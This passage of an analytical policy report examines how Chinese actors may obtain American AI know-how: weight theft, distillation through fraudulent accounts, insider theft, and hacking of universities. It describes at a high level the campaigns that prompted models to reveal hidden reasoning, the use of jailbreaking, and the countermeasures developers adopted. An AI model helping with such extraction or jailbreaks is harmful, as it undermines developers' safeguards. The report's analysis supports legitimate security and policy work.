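The entry on weights rests on the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of AI risks written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and that appears to have remained true for another year. In an article about a congressman's letter to AI companies, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN described direct theft of complete weights as still fairly rare, which could imply that some cases exist, but it gave no example. News reports in December 2026 about weak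 security at American developers warned of what could happen if someone stole their models, but did not describe an actual theft.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat because large files take longer to copy. American developers do not publish the size of their best models, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. An intruder would need about two and a half days to copy it at 100 megabits per second, and more than seven weeks at 5 megabits per second, a rate chosen to avoid attention.

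A developer that watches or limits its outgoing traffic therefore has a fair chance of noticing such a theft. But Chinese hackers are capable of carrying one out. The sample that i-Soon took from one Kazakh telecommunications company was more than a quarter of that size, and the intruders at NXP stayed for over two years. Code and research notes are far smaller, so hackers could steal them in minutes.

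### Is the security that good?

OpenAI's filters worked in 2024, and developers have improved their security since. Ordinary precautions, such as changing default passwords and updating software, also still help a good deal. Woodward and Rogoyski observed that even the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited the familiar weaknesses that these precautions fix.

Good security seems unlikely to have kept out a determined state. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the leading American developers were at or just below level 3 (The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Level 3 is enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State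 Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The two highest levels are for developers that expect to face states.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). It added that it limits what it discloses about its security to avoid helping attackers. The objection is fair, since outsiders could miss defenses that the company keeps secret, though they could also miss weaknesses.

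The same week, The New York Times cited American officials in reporting that suspected Chinese hackers had entered sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not confirm the report. If it is true, Chinese hackers can get into networks used by agencies with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company has.

Security specialists generally doubt that AI developers can protect themselves without help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and concluded that AI developers face state threats that no single company can handle. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that it could profit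 from their advice. But the judgment is common, and *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported similar calls for government oversight and more spending after the December story.

### Thefts that nobody has noticed or announced

Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years before the government warned about it. The public learned of the theft at NXP almost four years after it ended. Given such delays, a break-in at an AI developer in 2024 or 2025 could easily still be unknown, even to the victim.

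Victims also do not always disclose intrusions. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed, perhaps correctly, that the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government.

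AI developers publish a lot about how people misuse their products. One Anthropic report (2026), for example, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such reports help other potential victims and show that the developer is monitoring its customers. Disclosing a break-in at the developer itself would embarrass it, worry investors and perhaps show other hackers where to look, so the number of published break-ins is a poor measure of how many were attempted.

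Members of Congress do not seem to have the figures either. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine AI companies asking whether they could prevent Chinese spies from stealing their models, and whether they had a policy of reporting security threats to the government (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). Five months later, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for data on all known attempts to take their weights, CFi.CN reported. The intelligence agencies may know more than Congress has made public, but Khanna's request suggests that the companies do not publish such data.

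Chinese AI companies probably don't have stolen weights for the latest American models. American agencies say these companies are still querying American models on an industrial scale to train their own, and a company that had the weights could generate the answers on its own computers. An intelligence service could still have a copy that it does not share, or someone could have stolen an older model that is no longer worth copying.

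### Easier ways to get the same thing

Chinese companies may also not need to hack American AI developers to benefit from their models. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. A company that can get useful training data through ordinary-looking accounts has less reason to attempt a difficult break-in. It can also gain unwritten knowledge by hiring a developer's former employees.

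This explains the behavior of Chinese companies well, but it explains the MSS's behavior less well. Querying a model does not reveal its weights, its training code or the developer's unpublished plans. It also leaves the user dependent on the developer, which can cut off access, as Anthropic did when it closed the hackers' accounts in 2025. For an intelligence service that wants AI for its own operations, weights may be worth stealing even if Chinese companies can manage without them.

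### Is AI a low priority?

China's hackers may also have had other priorities. The group that wrote to OpenAI's staff had mostly political targets, i-Soon's main customers were police forces, and none of the organizations that Anthropic described in 2025 is known to be an AI developer. Intelligence services can take years to train people and build access in a new field, and before 2023 few officials anywhere saw AI companies as important targets.

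That argument has become weaker. Chinese planners now put AI at the top of their list of frontier technologies. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about the risks of AI in the journal of China's internet regulator and named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not say anyone had used them against China. But he has an obvious reason to find out how they work, since he regards them as a danger to his country's infrastructure. Witnesses at a House hearing in June had already warned that Chinese economic espionage was targeting AI, as Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*.

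Of the four explanations, low priority is probably the weakest for the period since 2025. Good security can explain why a few crude emails failed, but probably not why an intelligence service that was trying hard would have no known successes. The remaining explanations, easier routes and hidden thefts, may both be true. Chinese companies could be getting what they need through queries while Chinese spies work undetected inside a developer's network.

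### The records that would help

The explanations predict different things about records that AI developers and American agencies already hold.

| If the reason is | The records should show |
|---|---|
| Good security | Many serious attempts that defenders stopped early, and logs complete enough to rule out quiet successes |
| Undetected theft | Missing logs, or intruders whom the developer found only after months |
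| Undisclosed theft | Confirmed break-ins that the developer reported privately or not at all |
| Easier routes | Few attempts on networks, but many disguised accounts and approaches to employees |
| Low priority | Few attempts of any kind, while the same groups stay busy in other industries |

Answers to Khanna's request for all known attempts would provide part of this. Totals would not be enough, because one company might count every malicious email and another only confirmed break-ins. For each serious attempt, the developer would need to give the date, the systems the intruders reached, the files they opened or copied, and the evidence for blaming a particular country. It would also have to say how far back its logs go. Developers could give these details to a trusted body that publishes only combined figures, so no company would have to reveal its weaknesses publicly. Gekker and colleagues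 found support for something similar, and their experts ranked better sharing of incident reports second in importance among the measures they considered.

Anthropic could also say whether any of the roughly 30 targets in 2025 develops AI, without naming them. Thefts that the victims have missed are harder to detect. An outside team could search a developer's old logs for traces of servers and malware already known from other Chinese campaigns, but it would miss intruders who used new ones. American intelligence agencies might do better, because they could come across the stolen files in China.

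## Taking AI know-how through model queries and insiders

A Chinese company that wants to learn from an American AI developer can query its models or hire its staff. Both routes are much better documented in public than break-ins, partly because victims can detect them more easily. Developers log what their customers ask and can search the accounts of engineers who are about to leave.

### How distillation works

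Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers give it good answers to imitate, then set it hard problems and reward it for solving them. Good answers and reliable grading are expensive, but a stronger model can supply both.

Distillation trains a "student" model partly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers published the original method in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A teacher might label a photograph 90 percent "dog", 9 percent "wolf" and 1 percent "car", and the student could learn from this that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Companies that sell access to language models usually give customers only the generated text,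 so a competitor has to train its student on that.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes four ways to use a teacher model to train a student model. The teacher can write new problems and solutions, spell out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the student's attempts. Simple arithmetic is easy to grade, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another programming language. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning because it is such good training material.

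AI developers routinely use distillation. Google distills its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. The developers object when someone uses their models' answers to train a competing model, which their terms of use forbid.

The student model never receives the teacher's weights, and its developer still has to design it and pay for the computing power to train it. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that a company cannot steal a whole model this way but can speed up or skip some phases of building its own. According to a State Department cable quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, distilled models seem to match the originals on some benchmarks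 but lack their full performance.

Researchers know less about whether a teacher model's habits carry over to a model trained on its answers. Semafor reported that CTGT, a San Francisco lab, trained a model on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to see if it would inherit Chinese censorship. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, said it was still very uncertain whether such traits transfer. Anthropic expects a distilled model to lose most of the teacher's safeguards. That is plausible, because whoever picks the questions can leave out those the teacher would refuse to answer.

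### The disclosures of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China. It accused DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 model, of trying to "free-ride" on American work, and said it had linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, The News International reported. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The committee had already concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models, as Mahmood (2026) noted in testimony that April.

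Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it noticed the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world and did not accuse any Chinese company.

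Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, gave the most detail. It attributed a share of the 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to each of three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Why Anthropic blamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data led to particular researchers |
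| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of software tools | Account data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fit its published product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

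Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which spread the requests across the many accounts they run. But resellers also have many ordinary customers. Lawfare mentions students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. A disguised account is therefore poor evidence of distillation. Anthropic relied more on the pattern of the questions, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

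Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic has not published the account data. Anthropic also has a stake, since it supports export controls on chips and presented its findings as an argument for them. However, OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity on their own platforms.

### From the White House memo to the September advisory

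On April 23, White House science office head Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo to the heads of federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The timing was awkward because President Trump was about to visit Beijing, as Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would have the government publish a list of the organizations responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

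In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying from Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which it said was comparable to Fable 5.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official account on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and listed the American models each had allegedly used.

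| Company and the models it was improving | Period | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Since mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o and 4o mini, GPT-5 and its Codex and Pro versions, GPT-oss-20b; several Gemini 2.5 models; Grok Code Fast-1 |
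| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini and Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex and 5.2 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus |

The list is unusually specific, but some details are wrong or unexplained. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models it is listed as using came out. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek could not have used them by the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or may have got the dates wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot did not need to disguise its use of it. The agencies also complained that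 MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, although most customers buy Claude Code to write software.

The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customers, who will then get worse answers without knowing it.

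### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner thinks the evidence that Chinese companies distill American models is strong, but told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. The agencies based their stronger conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much distillation improved the resulting models.

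The scale is also easy to exaggerate. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research nonprofit, estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the example answers DeepSeek used to refine R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS compared the two figures and concluded that each company's share of the exchanges would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but even the combined total is only about 23 to 63 times as large.

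An equal split would give each company only 8 to 21 times as many tokens as the R1 examples, and the split was far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples, while MiniMax's would contain at least 120 billion. DeepSeek's real total could be much higher, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected and DeepSeek allegedly queried other developers' models too.

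The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. Based on the same figures and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek's known exchanges with Claude would have cost $14,000 to $38,000, less than 1 percent of the published cost. Including the price of the data would therefore barely change the total unless DeepSeek collected far more from other developers. The agencies' point is stronger if they mean what American companies spent building the models that produced the data, which no customer pays in full.

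Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by late July people were accusing Moonshot of copying it for Kimi K3. Moonshot thus had at most about six weeks to collect Fable's answers and use them. That may be enough time for some late post-training, but hardly enough to pre-train such a large model. K3 could have learned useful skills from Fable, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 before Fable was available.

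To measure the benefit of distillation directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outside analyst has the necessary data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since programming skills may be easier to copy, but Chinese companies may also care more about programming.

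CNAS argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not bother with distillation if it did not help them. This is reasonable, though it shows only that they expect a benefit. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". That sounds like an admission, and it also shows how badly distillation fits China's plans for self-reliance, since a company that trains on the answers of American models needs a new American model every few months.

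### Is it espionage?

The accused are companies that make and sell AI, not intelligence services, and the agencies do not describe any of them as breaking into a developer's network to get a model's answers. Some news reports missed this distinction. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. But the passage of the White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes disguised accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a model ignores its rules.

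Breaking the terms of use is a breach of contract. It could also be theft of trade secrets, though that is hard to judge under American law. The law allows a company to buy a competitor's product and take it apart to learn how it works, and querying a model is somewhat similar. But the law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening accounts under false names might qualify. Toner thinks using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as improper. The case for theft is probably strongest when a company uses deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that a model's developer hides, and weakest when it collects answers that any customer could get.

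If a state had ordered the queries, it would make sense to call them espionage even without a break-in. But the agencies wrote only that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness" and, later in the advisory, that the Chinese AI industry turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", which falls short of alleging that officials ordered it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by China's leaders but not directed by them.

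Awareness is also easy to establish, because any Chinese official who followed the news knew about the accusations once OpenAI and Anthropic made them public in February 2026. The government could have told the companies to stop, and apparently it did not. This supports a charge of tolerance, like the one Demers made about older trade-secret cases. But no messages have become public like those in the Jiangsu case, in which intelligence officers asked whether the malware was in place.

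CNAS suspects some coordination because the three companies Anthropic named used similar methods to get different things. But companies that buy access from the same kind of reseller will look similar even without coordination.

The Chinese state does benefit. CNAS reports that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that distilled models were being used or proposed for surveillance, military and cyber operations. But armies everywhere buy commercial technology, and military use of a model does not show that the state directed how the company built it.

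CNAS also defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorized extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or organizations under its jurisdiction. This excludes an American startup that uses the same false accounts to ask the same questions. Google, which did not limit its search in this way, found extraction attempts by companies around the world. The definition may suit a paper on national security, but readers can't use it to tell whether Chinese companies do this more than others.

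### The replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations baseless, GMA News reported. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

Scholars at Fudan University have answered more fully, arguing that Washington has extended its old story about intellectual property theft to distillation, preparing the way for export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms. They also think the issue has let the United States turn a domestic policy into a diplomatic campaign. They are largely right about what Washington is doing. The State Department's cable was meant partly to "lay the groundwork" for further action, and the House bill provides for sanctions. But a government can have political reasons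 for making a true accusation, and the scholars do not address the evidence from the accounts.

American publications have also questioned whether distillation should be called theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's description of it as theft "somewhat loaded", and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. CyberScoop noted that artists, authors and media organizations are suing American AI developers for training models on their work without permission.

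The comparison is fair up to a point. In both cases, a company trains a model on material that someone else paid to produce and did not offer for that purpose. A developer that thinks it acceptable to train on novels will have trouble explaining why training on a model's answers is theft. But most authors had no contract with the AI developers, whereas the developers' customers accept terms of use, and the Chinese companies allegedly hid who they were. A court could find against both sides. The objection weakens the American companies' moral position more than their factual claims.

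### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Much of it concerned the chips Google designs for its own AI work and the supercomputers that use them. This knowledge lets thousands of chips work on one model at the same time, and Google's customers could not have extracted it by querying Gemini.

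In 2023, while still working at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for Chinese needs. Ding also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two organizations controlled by the Chinese government build an AI supercomputer and develop AI chips.

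On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft, because prosecutors must prove that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

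According to Business Today (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended, at the relevant time, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay more than $189,000. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

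The jury and the judge disagreed about whether Ding was working for himself or for China, which is the most important question here. The talent application does not settle it. An entrepreneur seeking government support will naturally say that the project serves the nation, so the wording shows what Ding thought officials wanted to hear. If he wrote it after he had copied the files, it is even weaker evidence of his intentions when he took them. The case fits Shedd's looser version of the shopping-list theory fairly well, since no official seems to have ordered the theft but Ding knew what the state was likely to reward.

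There is also no public sign that Zhisuan ever built a computing system from Google's files.

### Other employees

Other cases, such as those at Micron and Apple, follow the same pattern, in which an employee leaves for a competitor or a new company. South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees of passing memory-chip processes to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer.

Employees also steal secrets for companies outside China. In 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged former employees of TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, over secrets from its most advanced process. The alleged beneficiary was a Japanese equipment maker. The same year, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model as he prepared to join OpenAI. Insider theft is a common risk in industries where a few experts are worth millions of dollars, so showing a Chinese link requires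 evidence from the particular case.

Much of what employees know is also impossible to police. Toner points out that an important training method may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they move between companies and countries. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed may save a new employer months of work without taking a file or even intending to reveal anything.

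### Queries, employees and hackers compared

The table compares the three routes from the point of view of a Chinese organization that wants American AI technology. Some entries are inferences from the cases above.

| | Querying a model | Using an employee | Hacking a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, and easy to increase or reduce | A salary, a fee or an investment, and the time to find the right person | Months of skilled work against a well-defended network |
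| Risk | Closed accounts, possible sanctions | Prison, mainly for the employee | Diplomatic trouble; little risk of arrest for hackers who stay in China |
| What it can yield | Training examples and grading | Designs, methods, unwritten experience | Potentially anything, including weights |
| What it misses | Weights, code and models that are not on sale | Whatever the employee could not see | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |
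| How long it lasts | Until the developer notices, and again with each new model | Until the employee leaves, or until the knowledge is out of date | Until the developer finds the intruder |

Querying a model costs far less than training a leading one, which Toner estimates at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At the same assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers Anthropic counted would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Resellers' discounts of 70 to 90 percent would lower that to between $150,000 and $1.2 million. Querying also saves the student's developer computing power, because the teacher runs in American data centers. This is especially valuable to Chinese companies because export controls limit their access to chips, though they still need chips of their own to train the student.

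The risks also fall on different people. Ding went to prison, not the officials who ran the talent program or the investors who might have profited. A company that queries a model risks losing its accounts, which it can replace, and perhaps its access to American technology, which is more serious. Some supporters of sanctions, including one writing in a second Just Security article, argue that technical defenses alone will not change the companies' behavior.

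For yield, a hacker who steals the weights is still in a class apart, but few organizations could carry out such a theft.

### Have the means moved away from hacking?

Google's analysts think model queries have replaced intrusions for some purposes. In their February report, they wrote that thieves used to need an intrusion to steal advanced technology, but that this is "no longer required" for many AI models offered as services. They also said they had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups they track. They can judge attempts on Google's own models well, but attempts on other developers' models much less well.

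The evidence for a general move away from hacking is weaker. There is no indication that MiniMax and Moonshot, which are private companies, ever hacked anyone, so their use of queries does not show a switch from hacking. CrowdStrike's count for 2025 shows no obvious slowdown among the groups that did hack for the state. If private companies take up distillation while the MSS carries on as before, hacking will make up a smaller share of the total without having declined. Tromblay's older cases also show that the use of insiders is not new.

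Some methods are easier to detect than others, which also distorts the comparison. Anthropic could count MiniMax's exchanges because they all passed through its own systems, but a skilled intruder would try to leave no such record. Public cases therefore exaggerate the role of queries, just as convictions exaggerate the role of insiders.

AI differs from aircraft engines and chips in one way that supports the idea of a shift. Comac could buy engines without learning how to make them, but an AI developer sells answers, and each answer is a small piece of training material. A customer can therefore buy for a few dollars what competitors in other industries would have to steal.

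That advantage may shrink because American developers have begun to hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and competitors without access cannot distill them. Better detection would also make querying harder. Both changes would give anyone who wants the newest capabilities more reason to recruit employees or break in. Toner warned senators that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention and money away from defenses against intruders and insiders.

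## University labs and AI policy experts

Much of what is known about AI can be found outside the companies that build it. Universities train the researchers those companies hire, and think tanks employ people who advise governments on regulation and export controls. Few of these organizations can spend as much on security as a large technology company.

### What a hacker could want from a university

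China can get most academic AI research without spying, because researchers post their papers online, often with the code, and people in China can read them the same day. Hackers can get what the papers leave out. Drafts and grant proposals show what a lab will publish in a year or two, and messages between colleagues describe experiments that failed. Some universities also do military research that they cannot publish. MIT, for example, runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US Defense Department.

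A professor's email account is useful to hackers even if the professor has no secrets, because officials and companies open messages from it. In 2025, hackers posing as graduate students wrote to Taiwan's chip companies from university accounts they had broken into.

University networks are also hard to defend. Students and visitors connect their own devices and leave after a few years, and departments often run their own servers. UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), written by a center that helps Texas institutions with security, advises them to list every server running one popular research program. The list should include servers that research groups set up without telling the IT department, which cannot update servers it doesn't know about.

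University labs seldom have the secrets that matter most in AI today. Few can afford to train a frontier model, so model weights and the most advanced training methods are mostly in companies. A spy would go to a university for new ideas, military applications and contact with people who may later work for an AI developer.

### Submarine research and routers

The largest published count of targeted universities concerns naval research rather than AI. In March 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that iDefense, a security unit of the consulting firm Accenture, had found Chinese hackers targeting at least 27 universities in the United States, Canada and Southeast Asia, including MIT, the University of Washington and the University of Hawaii. Most of the universities had programs or experts in undersea technology, and many had ties to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a Massachusetts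 research center that works with the US Navy.

The hackers' methods resembled those of APT40, the group whose alleged members in Hainan took a California university's research on underwater sound. The choice of victims is good evidence of the hackers' aim, because hackers who wanted universities in general would be unlikely to pick so many with the same specialty. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded. iDefense noticed university networks contacting servers that the hackers controlled, which suggests that some had been breached but does not show what the hackers took.

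The purpose of a campaign by Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into telephone companies' routers, is much less clear. The security firm Recorded Future reported that in December 2024 and January 2025 the group tried to break into more than 1,000 Cisco network devices worldwide, including some at about a dozen universities. Recorded Future thought the hackers possibly wanted research on telecommunications, engineering and technology, particularly at universities such as UCLA and the Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

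This explanation is a guess based on what those two universities are good at. The list also included Utah Tech University and a medical university in Vietnam, which fit the explanation less well. Universities run large, fast networks, and Salt Typhoon is usually interested in the traffic that passes through a router. It may have tried these devices only because nobody had updated them.

### UNC6508 and its search terms

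A group that Google calls UNC6508 looked for information on AI, among other subjects. It got in through REDCap, a web program that universities and hospitals use to run surveys and store research data. The first known intrusion was in September 2023, at a medical research institution in North America. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North American research institutions via REDCap servers* reports that three months later the hackers installed malware that recorded users' passwords as they logged in, and that when an administrator upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version.

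More than a year after the first break-in, the hackers used stolen passwords to take over an administrator's account and add a rule to the email system. Many organizations use such rules to check messages automatically for certain words, for example to stop employees from sending out confidential data. The hackers' rule, which they named "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "Patriot", forwarded matching messages to a Gmail account they controlled. Because such rules are an ordinary feature of the email system, security software had no malicious program to find.

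Google has not named the victims or said how many there were. *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Google described them as leading clinics, academic centers, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. None is identified as an AI lab. In February 2026, Google mentioned only one victim, an American research institution (The Hacker News, 2026). By June, it had found several in the United States and Canada, and its analyst Luke McNamara suspected there were more.

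The length of the intrusions is also uncertain. UT Austin RSOC says the hackers spent 14 months inside one medical university, but the dates it gives, September 2023 and November 2025, are 26 months apart. Google gives the same dates for the whole campaign and says only that the hackers stayed hidden for more than a year.

The email rule is more informative than the list of victims. It contained nearly 150 search terms, according to Vicens (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, and the hackers sought information on six subjects:

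- defense intelligence
- military strategy in the Indo-Pacific
- AI
- unmanned vehicles
- cyber warfare programs
- medical research

McNamara told Lyons that it was among the most interesting "grocery shopping lists" he had seen from a state-sponsored group. A large part of it concerned defense, with some terms that matched any email to or from a major defense company and others that were the addresses of particular people at small ones. Another term was "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in Guangdong in July 2025. The hackers may have been responding to a health emergency, as Xu Zewei allegedly did with COVID-19.

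Few public documents show what a Chinese group wanted as directly as this list does. The keywords Mandiant found in APT41's program in 2019 were about politics, but this list also covers technology. Several terms were misspelled, which suggested to Google that someone maintained the list by hand. That person could have been an intelligence officer copying instructions or a contractor guessing what would sell.

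The list is weaker evidence that the hackers wanted to learn how to build AI. Google put AI first among the research fields in the title of its report, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, but the hackers seem to have been at least as interested in weapons. The Google engineer Patrick Whitsell gave autonomous defense systems and uncrewed vehicles as examples of the advanced technology the group wanted, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The hackers may have been looking for AI that steers drones rather than AI that answers questions.

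The terms also do not explain why the group chose these victims. A hospital receives little email about Indo-Pacific strategy, though a military health institution may receive more. The hackers may have used the same list of terms against several kinds of organization and chosen some victims mainly because those organizations ran an outdated version of REDCap.

The table compares the university cases with the emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024, the clearest known attempt to obtain AI know-how.

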